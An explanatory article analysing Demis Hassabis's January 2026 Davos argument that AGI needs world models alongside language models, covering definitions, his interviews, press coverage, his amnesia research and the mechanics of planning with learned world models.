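# Demis Hassabis's argument at Davos in January 2026 that AGI needs world models as well as language models

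## What are language models, world models and AGI?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, gave several interviews at and around the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. He described what he thought researchers still needed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the full range of human intelligence. He thought large models of the kind behind today's chatbots would be a key component, though probably not the only one. He also thought AGI would need a "world model", meaning a system that can understand the mechanics and causes of the world. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2026) published one of these conversations as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*. The argument relies on the terms "large language model", "world model" and "AGI", and researchers have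 not agreed on definitions of the last two.

### Large language models

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, which is to say a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every possible next piece. These pieces are tokens. A short common word is usually one token, and a long or rare word may be several. After "The cup fell off the", the network might give 0.6 to "table", 0.2 to "shelf" and next to nothing to "Tuesday". In symbols it computes

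p(next token | earlier tokens)

where the bar means "given". To produce a whole answer, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Inside the network an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In "the cup fell because it was near the edge", attention lets the representation of "it" take in information from "cup".

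Training begins with values set at random. A program runs the network over an enormous body of text, and at each position it compares the prediction with the token that really came next. The penalty for that position, the loss, is

loss = −log p(actual next token | earlier tokens)

and training adjusts the values, a little at a time, to bring the average loss down. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 on the right token costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The formula contains nothing about grammar, history or physics. The network acquires any of these only so far as they help with the next token, and researchers disagree a good deal about how far that is.

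After this stage, a network only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, because the web contains lists of questions. To get it to answer questions, developers train it further on examples of instructions with good replies, and then on judgements about which of two replies is better. To improve its reasoning, they give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, let it write out long working, and reinforce the attempts that end correctly. The finished model still outputs probabilities for the next token, but these now partly reflect what solved problems during training, so a model from 2026 does more than predict the next word of internet text.

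The word "language" in "language model" is now used loosely too. A token can stand for a patch of an image or a slice of sound as well as a piece of a word, and a network can learn from all of them together. A model that handles several kinds of data in this way is multimodal. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that Gemini, Google's main family of models, was "multimodal from the beginning", able to handle images and video, and that the plan was eventually to merge everything into one model. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (2025), Google DeepMind and OpenAI were both betting that a world model would form inside a network by itself if the training data were varied enough. We may therefore learn little about Gemini from an experiment that shows a weakness in a text-only model. Hassabis used a broader term, "foundation models", for the component he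 was sure AGI would need. It covers any large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks.

### World models

A world model predicts how a situation will change, especially in response to an action. The usual definition comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward:

p(next state | current state, action)

The state describes which objects are there at one moment, where they are and how fast they are moving. The action is whatever an agent does next. An agent is a person, robot or program that chooses actions to pursue a goal and observes the results.

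Suppose a cup stands on a table with its centre 12 centimetres from the edge, and each push from a robot's finger slides it 5 centimetres towards the edge. Given the state "12 centimetres, at rest" and the action "push", a good world model puts most of its probability on "7 centimetres, at rest". A second push leaves the centre 2 centimetres from the edge, and a third takes it past the edge, so the cup tips over and falls. If the third action is "stop" instead, the cup stays where it is. When a language model is given the words "She pushed the cup towards the edge of the table and it", the most likely next word is probably "fell", partly because people seldom write about cups that stayed put. This is a prediction about what people write after such words, and it can't be checked against a particular cup because the sentence gives no distance or force.

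The contrast between language models and world models is easy to exaggerate. Anyone can type the distances into a chatbot and ask how many pushes the cup will survive, and a network might predict text about cups well because it internally tracks where the cup is. Both formulas predict what comes next from what came before. They differ in whether they predict text or a state of the world, and in whether the agent's action is a separate term.

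Real agents receive only observations, such as the pixels from a camera, and never the state itself. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore describes an agent that assigns probabilities to possible states and revises them as observations arrive. If a cereal box blocks the camera's view of the cup, the robot can still predict where the last push left the cup. Once the cup is visible again, the robot raises the probability of the positions that fit the new image and lowers the others.

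The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head could try out alternatives and pick the best before acting. According to Quanta Magazine, a program called SHRDLU used a handmade model of toy blocks on a table to answer questions about them in the late 1960s, but handmade models did not work in messier settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on the approach, saying that "the world is its own best model". Other researchers continued to work on models that a machine could learn for itself. In 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, a learned model, planning and action in a single loop.

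In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built a world model small enough to follow step by step. They let an agent drive at random through 10,000 runs of a racing game viewed from above, and recorded the images and actions. One network learned to compress each image into 32 numbers, a latent state, which is a compact description that the network works out for itself. A second network learned to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and a memory of earlier steps. It gave probabilities for different outcomes because many such games involve chance. Only a third part, the controller, received the score. It learned to steer, accelerate and brake with 867 adjustable values, compared with more than four million in the image network.

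With the compressed image alone, the controller averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled on sharp corners. A slightly larger controller averaged 788. When Ha and Schmidhuber also gave the smaller controller access to the predictive network's memory, the average rose to 906, just over the 900 that counted as solving the game, and the results varied far less between trials. The controller drove well without planning ahead, because the memory carried information about what was likely to come next. In another game, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs, they trained the controller entirely inside the predictive network's own version of the game, which they called a dream, before moving it to the real one. These are small, closed games, and modelling one racetrack generator is far simpler than modelling the world. But the experiments showed that a learned predictor could improve an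 agent's decisions and also serve as its training environment.

### Three uses of one phrase

Since 2018 the term has come to be used much more broadly than this definition. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) counts at least six kinds of research object now called world models. Three uses matter for Hassabis's argument.

Some researchers use "world model" to mean structure inside a network that learned to do something else. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) makes this precise with the example of a robot whose network turns camera images into motor commands. The network uses a world model if its calculation splits into two stages and the output of the first matches a simplified description of the robot's surroundings. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, of the Santa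 Fe Institute, describes a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT that ranks such models from poor to rich, with the solar system as the example. At the bottom is a table of memorised answers. Next is a map, which can show which planet is nearest the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be later. Only a simulator that includes gravity can work out how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. Whether a network has a world model therefore depends on which of these counts as one.

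Other people mean a system that generates video of a scene, sometimes frame by frame as a user steers through it, as Google DeepMind's Genie does. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li calls such systems renderers in World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from the company she founded. What matters in a renderer is how the picture looks. In her example a generated drone shot of a city appears flawless from above, and the buildings fall apart when one tries to drive between them. (Her company sells a rival kind of product, one that outputs explicit three-dimensional structure, so she has a stake in the distinction.)

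In the sense closest to Craik's, a world model is a predictor used for planning. A robot that has to bring the cup near the edge without dropping it can run its model forward through "push, push, stop" and through "push, push, push". Each run gives an imagined trajectory, which is a sequence of predicted future states. Comparing many trajectories before choosing what to do is called search. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) stresses the distinction between the model, which predicts what would happen, and the planner, which chooses what to do. The distinction helps diagnose failures. If the robot knocks the cup to the floor, the model may have predicted the slide wrongly, or the model may have been right and the planner may have had a bad goal or searched too little.

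A model that succeeds in one of these senses may fail in the others. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* notes that a video generator can produce realistic futures yet lose track of whatever is out of view, while a model with an excellent compact state for control may produce poor images. The 2026 survey *World Models*, which shares its title with Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, proposes the name "predictive world models" for systems that forecast the results of actions and support decisions, and "generative world simulators" for those that produce realistic images or other sensory data without necessarily allowing control. The proposal is sensible, though Li expects the categories to merge because drawing a cup, predicting its fall and picking it up require largely the same knowledge.

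Mitchell has repeatedly criticized the loose use of "world model". She called the term a buzzword in 2025, and in the second part of her essay, *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLMs* (2025), she wrote that the notion is "not rigorously defined". By August 2026 she had gone further, saying in Jiang Duhui's Chinese-language feature *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (2026) that the term has come to stand for everything present AI systems lack. She worries that the industry will use it as a label for every gap between those systems and AGI. Hassabis's claim that AGI needs a world model could turn out to be false under the reinforcement learning definition, but if a world model is whatever today's AI is missing, the claim is true by definition.

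### AGI

Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he defines AGI as a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". In science, it would have to be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did with general relativity, or a conjecture that opens up a field, not just solve hard problems that others have posed. In art, it would have to be able to create a new genre, as he credits Picasso and Mozart with doing, rather than just a skilful pastiche. He also includes physical intelligence, citing elite athletes as an example of what human bodies can do. A single system would need the potential to do all of this.

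Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a machine superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done these things with ordinary brains. He reserved "superintelligence" for abilities no human has, such as thinking in 14 dimensions. His answer works for each ability separately but less well for the combination, since no physicist of Einstein's rank has also composed like Mozart and been an Olympic gymnast. He seems to be measuring the machine against the full range of what human brains can do, which is a legitimate standard but far stricter than "as capable as a person".

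Other definitions of AGI require much less. Benjamin Larsen, an AI safety lead at the World Economic Forum, said on its podcast that the Forum's expert council on AGI uses a working definition of a system that can perform tasks demanding human-like cognitive function "in a range of digital settings". He thought some systems already did this to some extent, though they did not switch between domains as easily as humans do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further, telling Kantrowitz in late 2025 that AGI is under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree it had already passed. Hassabis flatly rejected this and said that AGI should not become a marketing term.

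The case for world models depends partly on how AGI is defined. A system could meet the council's standard through digital work alone, so anyone who says it needs a world model has to show that digital work requires one. Hassabis's definition also requires the machine to match people at running, climbing and catching, and it is hard to see how it could do so without some means of predicting how bodies and objects move. The physical part of his definition therefore supports much of his conclusion, even without evidence about language models.

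## What did Hassabis say at Davos, and where did he say it?

Hassabis gave at least seven interviews and talks in Davos in the week of 19 January 2026, and two more interviews shortly before he travelled there. He told Kantrowitz that a world model was essential for AGI. But on a panel that week he mentioned world models only once, in the last minute, as something researchers would need if another route failed.

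### The appearances at Davos

Hassabis made the argument most fully in a conversation with Kantrowitz, recorded on stage. It came out on 21 January as Big Technology Podcast's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2026), and Kantrowitz published a lightly edited transcript eight days later.

Early on, Kantrowitz put to him a sceptic's complaint that developers had added tricks to LLMs, and that a model that can search the web still won't remember what it finds. Hassabis replied that "maybe" AGI needed one or two more big breakthroughs. He listed continual learning, better memory, more efficient context windows, and better long-term reasoning and planning. Continual learning means that a model keeps changing after its training ends. A context window is the amount of text and other data a model can consider at once. Hassabis first asked for longer windows, then corrected himself and asked for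 more efficient ones, because a brain saves effort by keeping what matters instead of storing everything.

He was most definite about continual learning. Google had released a feature called Personal Intelligence the week before, and he described it as "baby steps" towards an assistant that learns about its user. He wanted a technique that changes the model itself over time, which would go deeper than putting the user's data in the context window, but he said this "has not been cracked yet". He thought DeepMind's game-playing programs were the best earlier work on the problem. But games are much easier than the real world, and he did not know whether the same methods would work there.

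World models were not on this list but came up later, when Kantrowitz asked why Hassabis had named Nano Banana, Google's image generator, as a system close to AGI. Hassabis said he found Veo, the company's video generator, more interesting, and described it as a step towards a world model. He said he thought a world model would be "essential for AGI" because it would let a system plan far ahead in the real world, an ability already on his list.

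The panel was called "The Day After AGI". Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, chaired it, and the other speaker was Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. In the World Economic Forum's automatically generated transcript, which may contain errors, most of what Hassabis says about missing capabilities concerns science. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because one can verify the output, whereas checking a prediction about physics or a new chemical compound may need an experiment, which takes longer. He thought coming up with the question or hypothesis was much harder still, and called it the highest level of scientific creativity. He expected AI systems to manage it eventually, but said "there may be one or two missing ingredients", which he didn't name.

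With seconds left in the panel, Minton Beddoes asked both men what would have changed when they met again in a year. Amodei said the thing to watch was AI systems building AI systems. Hassabis agreed, then mentioned world models and continual learning, which he thought would "need to be cracked if self-improvement doesn't sort of deliver the goods". That condition makes the claim weaker than the one he made to Kantrowitz.

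He may have meant that a self-improving system could reach AGI without a world model, or that AI systems would invent one so human researchers wouldn't have to. A later part of the Kantrowitz interview fits the second reading better. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, a fuller version of the transcript, Kantrowitz asked what would happen if LLMs mastered human knowledge and then went beyond it, as DeepMind's AlphaZero program had gone beyond human play in Go. "That would be the AGI moment," Hassabis said, adding that the system might have to help invent the techniques that took it further. Still, a 15-second answer is too short to interpret with much confidence.

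He was unsure that the condition would hold. Earlier on the panel, he had said it was unknown whether AI could improve itself without human involvement. He could see this working in coding and mathematics, but he said that in messier fields it might require AGI, and that hardware might limit the speed where robots were involved.

Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Hassabis for 26 minutes at Bloomberg House in Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), dated 20 January, summarizes the interview with short quotations, so only some of his exact wording is known. According to this summary, he again put scientific creativity first, saying that finding the right question is often "way harder than finding the answer". He also named continual learning and consistency. He said today's systems have "jagged intelligence", very good at some things and poor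 at others, and that an agent that is good at 95% of a task is not much use to someone who wants to hand over the whole task. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs, "maybe a small handful, less than five", with world models and better long-term planning among the candidates. The summary connects world models with Genie, Google DeepMind's interactive world model, on which Hassabis works directly.

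Consistency is an odd item on the list because it describes how well the finished system performs across many tasks, while memory or a world model is something engineers could try to build. A lab might achieve consistency by adding a new component or by training the existing ones for longer.

The journalist Alex Heath interviewed Hassabis in front of a live audience at Brunswick Home, another venue on the sidelines of the Forum. Heath's published version, *Demis Hassabis on what's next for Google DeepMind*, says they discussed what is missing on the road to AGI, along with Gemini, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. Heath found him more conservative about the rate of progress than some of his peers. Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis Thinks Ads in Chatbots Are a Bad Idea* (2026) summarizes a 26-minute interview that covers much the same ground and is probably the same one. It also describes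 his AGI timeline as more conservative than that of many peers. Heath's introduction doesn't list the missing capabilities, so it doesn't show how much weight Hassabis gave to world models. The part that went viral was about advertising in chatbots.

The other Davos interviews add little on this question. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Alyson Shontell asked mainly about his career and Google's recovery. He mentioned "our world model" in passing and said "there's more than just large language models", but he was describing Google's range of products, not what AGI requires. Squawk Pod's *Davos 2026* (2026) carried a 15-minute conversation with CNBC's Andrew Ross Sorkin about Gemini, AGI and jobs. telecomlive's *ET@Davos 2026* (2026) reported that he told the Economic Times AGI should lead to a fresh understanding of how the world works,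 but he was referring to new scientific theories, not world models.

### Two interviews from before Davos

CNBC released its interview with Hassabis on 15 January 2026 as *How DeepMind Plans to Reach AGI Safely*, an episode of its podcast The Tech Download. Arjun Kharpal and Steve Kovach interviewed him in London, so quotations from the episode are not from Davos, although the argument is much the same. According to CNBC's description of the episode, current models lack reasoning, planning and continual learning, and world models "will likely converge with today's LLMs".

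In its account of the same interview, Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) reports that LLMs excel at language and reasoning but lack an understanding of the physical world. The two descriptions differ on reasoning. Hassabis may have separated reasoning about a contained problem from reasoning over a long plan, since he asked for better "long-term reasoning" when he spoke to Kantrowitz, but neither description is detailed enough to confirm this. Both report that he saw world models as an important next step. The word "converge" suggests that he expected world models and LLMs to grow together rather than one to replace the other.

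Semafor published Reed Albergotti's interview with Hassabis during the Davos week, but the two had spoken before the trip. *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that high-bandwidth memory chips were scarce, that labs had to divide their computers between training new models and serving users, and that commercial pressure had made researchers publish less, all of which affect how fast the field can move. The article doesn't mention world models or capabilities that AI lacks, so it is not evidence for or against Hassabis's argument.

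### What was on the list each time

Four of these appearances have enough detail to compare.

| Missing capability | CNBC podcast, London | Bloomberg House | Panel with Amodei | Kantrowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, if self-improvement falls short | Yes |
| World models | Yes | Yes | Yes, if self-improvement falls short | Yes, "essential" |
| Long-term planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
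| Posing new questions | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better memory | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No | Yes |
| Consistency | Not mentioned | Yes | No | No |

The CNBC and Bloomberg columns are based on other people's summaries, so "not mentioned" there may only mean that nobody wrote the point down. Still, continual learning and world models are the only two items that came up all four times. This is some evidence that world models were a settled part of his thinking, rather than an idea prompted by Kantrowitz's question about an image generator. He also told Kantrowitz that world models were one of the areas he was spending his own time on, along with smart glasses and robotics.

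Hassabis's list is longer than "one or two breakthroughs" suggests, so he must have expected a single advance to supply several of the items. That is plausible for some of them. A model that could learn continually might need less from its context window, because it would already have absorbed the important facts. It is less obvious that the same advance would teach a system to pose a good scientific question. His looser figure at Bloomberg House, fewer than five, fits the list better.

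### How sure he was

Hassabis was more confident about some parts of this argument than others. He told Kantrowitz he was sure that large foundation models would be "the key component of the final AGI systems", so he rejected the view, which he attributed to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that they are a dead end.

He left open whether AGI would need anything else. The only debate in his mind was "are they a key component or the only component?" He said it remained to be seen whether scaling up existing ideas would be enough or the field needed one or two really big innovations. He thought the innovations would be needed, "probably, if you were to push me". At Bloomberg House he seems to have been more evenly divided. Stellar Moments reports that he gave 50/50 odds that transformers, the attention-based networks behind today's LLMs, would be enough to reach AGI, though this is the site's paraphrase.

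The two options are also hard to separate, because Hassabis counts a good deal of invention as scaling. He said that scaling up "also involves innovation", and that Google DeepMind was pursuing both scaling and new architectures "with maximum force". If a lab reached AGI through fifty modest improvements to present methods, both sides could claim to have been right. The company's spending is also weak evidence of what he really expects, because it is funding both approaches.

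He sounded firmer about world models, with only an "I think" before "essential". He could consistently say this and also say that foundation models might turn out to be the only component, provided a world model can form inside a foundation model. His other remarks suggest that he thought this possible. He treated Veo, itself a large trained network, as an early step towards a world model, and he planned to merge everything into one model. He was therefore calling the ability to model the world essential, and he did not tell Kantrowitz that it had to come from a separate component. "AGI needs world models as well as language models" is a fair summary of his view only if it allows for one network to be both.

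He also had a commercial interest in the claim. When Kantrowitz asked about Anthropic's coding products, Hassabis praised them, then said the company made no image, multimodal or world models: "They just do coding and language models". Google makes all three. If AGI needs world models, Google has spent its money well and one of its main rivals lacks something it needs. Hassabis may still be right, and he may have built Google's research programme around a belief he already held. But his confidence is weak evidence for the claim, which should be judged on the reasons he gave.

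### Odds and dates

The most widely quoted figure is a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. On the panel, Minton Beddoes stated it when she reminded Hassabis that a year earlier he had given even odds by the end of the decade, and asked whether he stood by this. He answered that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". Stellar Moments reports the same figure from Bloomberg House.

He also gave a forecast of five to ten years to CNBC, to Kantrowitz and later on the same panel. Taken literally, the two forecasts don't quite match. Five years from January 2026 is January 2031, so a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 puts half of the probability before the five-to-ten-year period begins. He probably meant "not very soon, but not far off" rather than an exact range. The 50% figure is better for scoring the forecast later because it has a date.

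Late in their conversation, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether heavy spending on AI infrastructure might end in a collapse. Hassabis thought this plausible but unlikely, called AI the most transformative technology in human history, and said of the timelines, "Is it two years or five years?" He didn't say what the two or five years referred to. Earlier he had put AGI five to ten years away, so it would be a mistake to read the later remark as a shorter forecast.

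He gave earlier dates for robotics, telling Fortune that he expected "breakthrough moments" over the next 18 months or so and saying at Bloomberg House that it would take 18 months to two years. A robot with the physical skill that his definition of AGI requires would presumably come later. Because that definition is so strict, his 50% estimate isn't directly comparable with forecasts from people who define AGI less strictly.

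### How the press reported it

The strongest version of his view in the press came from Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) wrote that, according to Hassabis and LeCun, LLMs "are not a path to human-level intelligence". Kahn added that LeCun "went further", but a reader would still conclude that Hassabis had ruled LLMs out. Hassabis did not do so in the published transcripts. He was certain that foundation models would be part of AGI, and he did not rule out the possibility that they would be all of it.

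When Kantrowitz asked about the limits of "the large language model paradigm", Hassabis spoke of foundation models, a wider category than LLMs, and did not distinguish models trained on text alone from multimodal ones. At Bloomberg House, according to Stellar Moments, he called LLMs themselves "a massively important component of the final system". Both remarks weaken a possible defence of Kahn, that Hassabis thought text-only models led nowhere and only multimodal ones were promising.

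Smaller changes in the article have the same effect. Kahn quoted Hassabis as saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" AGI. In the transcript, Hassabis says this straight after giving the example of inventing a new genre of art. That ability is part of what he means by AGI, so the quotation is not unfair, but his immediate point was narrower. Kahn also wrote that Hassabis gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade "though not through models built exactly like today's AI systems". On the panel, Hassabis said only that there may be one or two missing ingredients.

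Kahn's article may also include a remark by Hassabis that is missing from the transcripts. Several of Kahn's quotations come from what he called a later, "Google-sponsored talk", and they match the Kantrowitz recording almost word for word. But Kahn's list of gaps includes the ability to learn from just a few examples, which is not in Kantrowitz's text. Kantrowitz edited the conversation for length, so Hassabis may well have said it on stage.

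*Google DeepMind CEO*, the English translation of a report by the German technology site heise, turns Hassabis's estimate into a minimum by saying he expects AGI in five to ten years "at the earliest". It also presents "goldfish brain" as his own description of today's AI, but the phrase was Kantrowitz's. Hassabis agreed that using a model does not change it, but he did not repeat the insult and talked instead about what his lab was doing to fix the problem.

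## What does he mean by a world model, and why would AGI need one?

At Davos, Hassabis argued that AGI needs a world model to plan. He told Kantrowitz that people make very long-term plans quite effortlessly, such as spending four years on a degree to have a better job ten years later. He thought that AI systems could make short plans but not yet long ones. He added that a robot would need to imagine "many trajectories" from its present situation to complete a task.

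### What he means by the term

At Davos, Hassabis defined a world model as a system that can understand "the mechanics and the causality of the world", much as he had for months. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2025 (*Transcript for Demis Hassabis*), he described it as a model of the mechanics and physics of the world and the things in it, and said "a true AGI system" would need one. That December he told the mathematician Hannah Fry, on Google DeepMind: The Podcast, that it was a model that understands "the cause-and-effect of the mechanics of the world". Each time he connected it with intuitive physics, the everyday sense of how objects and liquids behave. He meant the kind of knowledge a child has, such as that a glass pushed off a table may shatter and spill, rather than the equations a PhD student could write down.

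A world model in this sense does not have to cover the whole world. Hassabis told Fry that scientists could use specialized ones for the weather or for materials at the atomic level. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise does not require a world model to capture every aspect of an environment.

"Mechanics" and "causality" are different requirements. Hassabis told Fridman he had once expected that a system would have to act in the world to learn intuitive physics, and was surprised that watching video seemed to be enough. But watching mainly teaches which things tend to occur together. After enough street scenes, a system could predict wet pavements from open umbrellas without knowing that opening an umbrella doesn't wet the pavement. A planner has to know what its own actions will cause, so most of his argument depends on causality.

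His example of the degree also fits his definition badly. Whether a degree leads to a better job depends on exams, employers and money, and a system that had learned how liquids pour would predict none of these any better. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about careers. If Hassabis's "world" includes people and institutions, LLMs may already have much of the model he wants. If he means the physical world, his argument is much stronger for robots than for career planning. He told Fry that language contains more about the world than even linguists may have imagined. He thought it left out spatial and sensory information, such as how things are arranged and move, the angles of a robot's motors, and smells.

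### The patients who could not imagine a beach

Hassabis studied human imagination at University College London before he founded DeepMind in 2010. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether five men with amnesia could imagine events that had never happened. The men's hippocampus, which people need to remember the events of their lives, was damaged on both sides of the brain.

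An interviewer read out a short cue, such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. The participant had to invent the scene rather than recall one, and describe it in as much detail as he could. Seven of the ten cues were for ordinary settings, such as a pub or a museum, and three were for events in the participant's own future, such as the coming weekend. Ten healthy men, two matched to each patient, did the same task.

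The patients' scenes averaged 27.54 out of 60 for overall richness, and the healthy men's averaged 45.06. The gap was more revealing in spatial coherence, which was measured by having participants pick statements that described each scene, such as seeing the whole scene at once or seeing separate images. On a scale from −6 to +6, the patients averaged 0.10 and the healthy men 3.68. One patient did no better in extra scenarios with relevant pictures, sounds and smells in front of him, so the problem was probably not a lack of material. Hassabis and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus may supply the spatial setting that holds an imagined event together. A patient in Mullally and Maguire's *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* (2014) described the experience: "There is no scene in front of me here."

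The group had only five patients, and one of them, P01, imagined scenes normally although he had lost nearly half the volume of both hippocampi. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) found a second such man, Jon, whose damage dated from infancy and who scored 42.80 for richness, well within the healthy range. Both men still had some activity in what remained of the hippocampus, which may explain their results. Mullally and Maguire report that the main finding held up in seven new patients. *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, by other researchers, raises the possibility that the more of their past patients have forgotten, the more they struggle to invent scenes.

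Hassabis has since connected this research with AI. At the Cannes advertising festival in June 2026 he described human imagination as a kind of physics simulator, according to a Chinese account of the talk, 凤凰网's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们！”面对核心团队被挖，谷歌DeepMind掌门人的回应挺硬* (2026). The study is a reasonable source of inspiration for world models but weak evidence that AGI needs one, because the patients were only asked to describe scenes, not to plan. A later experiment, reported in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia* (2014), counts against the need for one. Mullally and Maguire asked patients with the same kind of damage to work out how complex events might have gone differently. The patients did about as well as healthy people, apart from a subtle difference. So at least some reasoning about causes seems to survive when the ability to construct scenes is impaired, and a machine might manage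 some of it in words.

### The argument in steps

Hassabis was answering questions on a stage, so he did not spell out every step. Written out in full, with the missing steps supplied, the argument goes:

1. AGI must be able to plan over long periods in the real world. (He says this, on the grounds that humans do it.)
2. Such planning needs predictions of what actions will cause. (He says that planning needs world models, but gives no reason why nothing else would do.)
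3. Present LLMs do not make these predictions well enough. (Supplied. He says only that present systems cannot make long-term plans.)
4. More training of the present kind will not correct this. (Supplied. He leaned towards thinking that AGI would need new ideas, but left the question open.)

So something must be added to present LLMs to reach AGI.

The requirement to plan follows easily from Hassabis's definition of AGI. The claim about LLMs' predictions has weaker support, because a system can plan badly for other reasons. It might predict the results of each action correctly and then lose track of its plan. Poor memory or an inability to keep learning, both of which Hassabis lists as gaps, could also ruin a ten-year plan. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that current LLM agents do have partial world models, but that these are scattered across prompts, network weights, stored data,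 tools and controlling code, where they are hard to inspect and update. On that view, the agents may need better-organized knowledge more than new knowledge.

The "something" in the conclusion need not be a separate module. More video and robot data for the same network could also count.

### Planning by imagined trajectories

The cup from earlier has its centre 12 centimetres from the edge of a table. A robot has two moves to get it as close to the edge as possible without knocking it off. On each move, it can wait, push the cup 5 centimetres or shove it 9 centimetres, so there are nine possible sequences.

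The robot begins with the present state and one sequence, say "push, push". Its world model predicts that the first push will leave the cup at 7 centimetres. The robot feeds this predicted state back into the model with the second push and gets 2 centimetres, which completes one imagined trajectory. It does the same for the other eight sequences and scores each trajectory by the distance left at the end, rejecting any in which the cup falls.

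| First move | then wait | then push | then shove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12 cm | 7 cm | 3 cm |
| Push | 7 cm | 2 cm | falls |
| Shove | 3 cm | falls | falls |

The best sequence is "push, push". A robot that planned only one move ahead would shove, because that gets the cup to 3 centimetres at once, but it would then have no safe way to improve on that. After the first push, the robot should look at the cup again and repeat the whole calculation from the cup's actual position.

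Hassabis has similarly said that simulation lets you "try out many things in theory and then select the best path", a remark that appears in The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. But the number of paths grows quickly. With three options per move, there are 59,049 sequences of ten moves and about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty. Go has around 10^170 possible positions, and Hassabis told Fridman that DeepMind made the search manageable by building a model that guided it towards promising options. A planner for the real world would need similar guidance, because it can't simulate every possibility.

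### How errors compound

Because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next, a small error rate matters more as a plan gets longer. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets 100 steps in a row right is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. Hassabis has used a harsher example. Computer Weekly reported him saying that with a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps, the error "compounds like compound interest" until the result is random. The chance of 5,000 correct steps would be about 1.5 × 10^−22. To have an even chance, the model could make only one error in roughly 7,200 steps. He thought that world models had made good progress, and that the difficulty was how best to combine them with planning.

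These figures assume that every step has to be right and that nobody checks along the way. The robot with the cup does check, so if a push moves the cup 6 centimetres instead of 5, the next camera image shows it and the error doesn't carry into later steps. But one error often leads to more. Once a model has predicted a strange state, it may have to continue from a situation unlike anything in its training, where it will probably do worse.

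The length of a step matters as well. A model that predicts video at 24 frames a second takes 100 steps to cover about four seconds. Someone planning a degree thinks of perhaps six events over ten years, rather than imagining every frame: apply, enrol, pass, graduate, find a vacancy, get the job. If each step has a 99% chance of going right, all six go right 94% of the time. For the long-term planning Hassabis has in mind, a world model probably has to predict in large, abstract steps, and a model that generates realistic video may not be able to do that.

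### The case for acting without a model

If long predictions are so fragile, it may be better not to rely on them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called the world its own best model, argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could come from a tight loop of sensing and acting, with no internal representation of the world. A robot built this way pushes the cup a little, looks, and pushes again. It doesn't need to predict where the cup will be because it can look again, and each new observation carries no error from earlier predictions.

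*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) concedes that developments have largely supported Brooks's view. Engineers have built agents that handle a wide range of tasks without an explicit world model. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing controller also drove well without planning ahead, though it had help from a predictive network.

Looking at the result of an action is too late if the cup is already on the floor or the student has spent four years on the wrong degree. But training can build foresight into reactions, so an agent that has knocked over thousands of cups in training may slow down near an edge without predicting anything at that moment. It is harder to say whether such training has in effect taught the agent a world model.

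### Richens and colleagues' theorem

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind answered this question with a proof. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can always see the true state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action does never change. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

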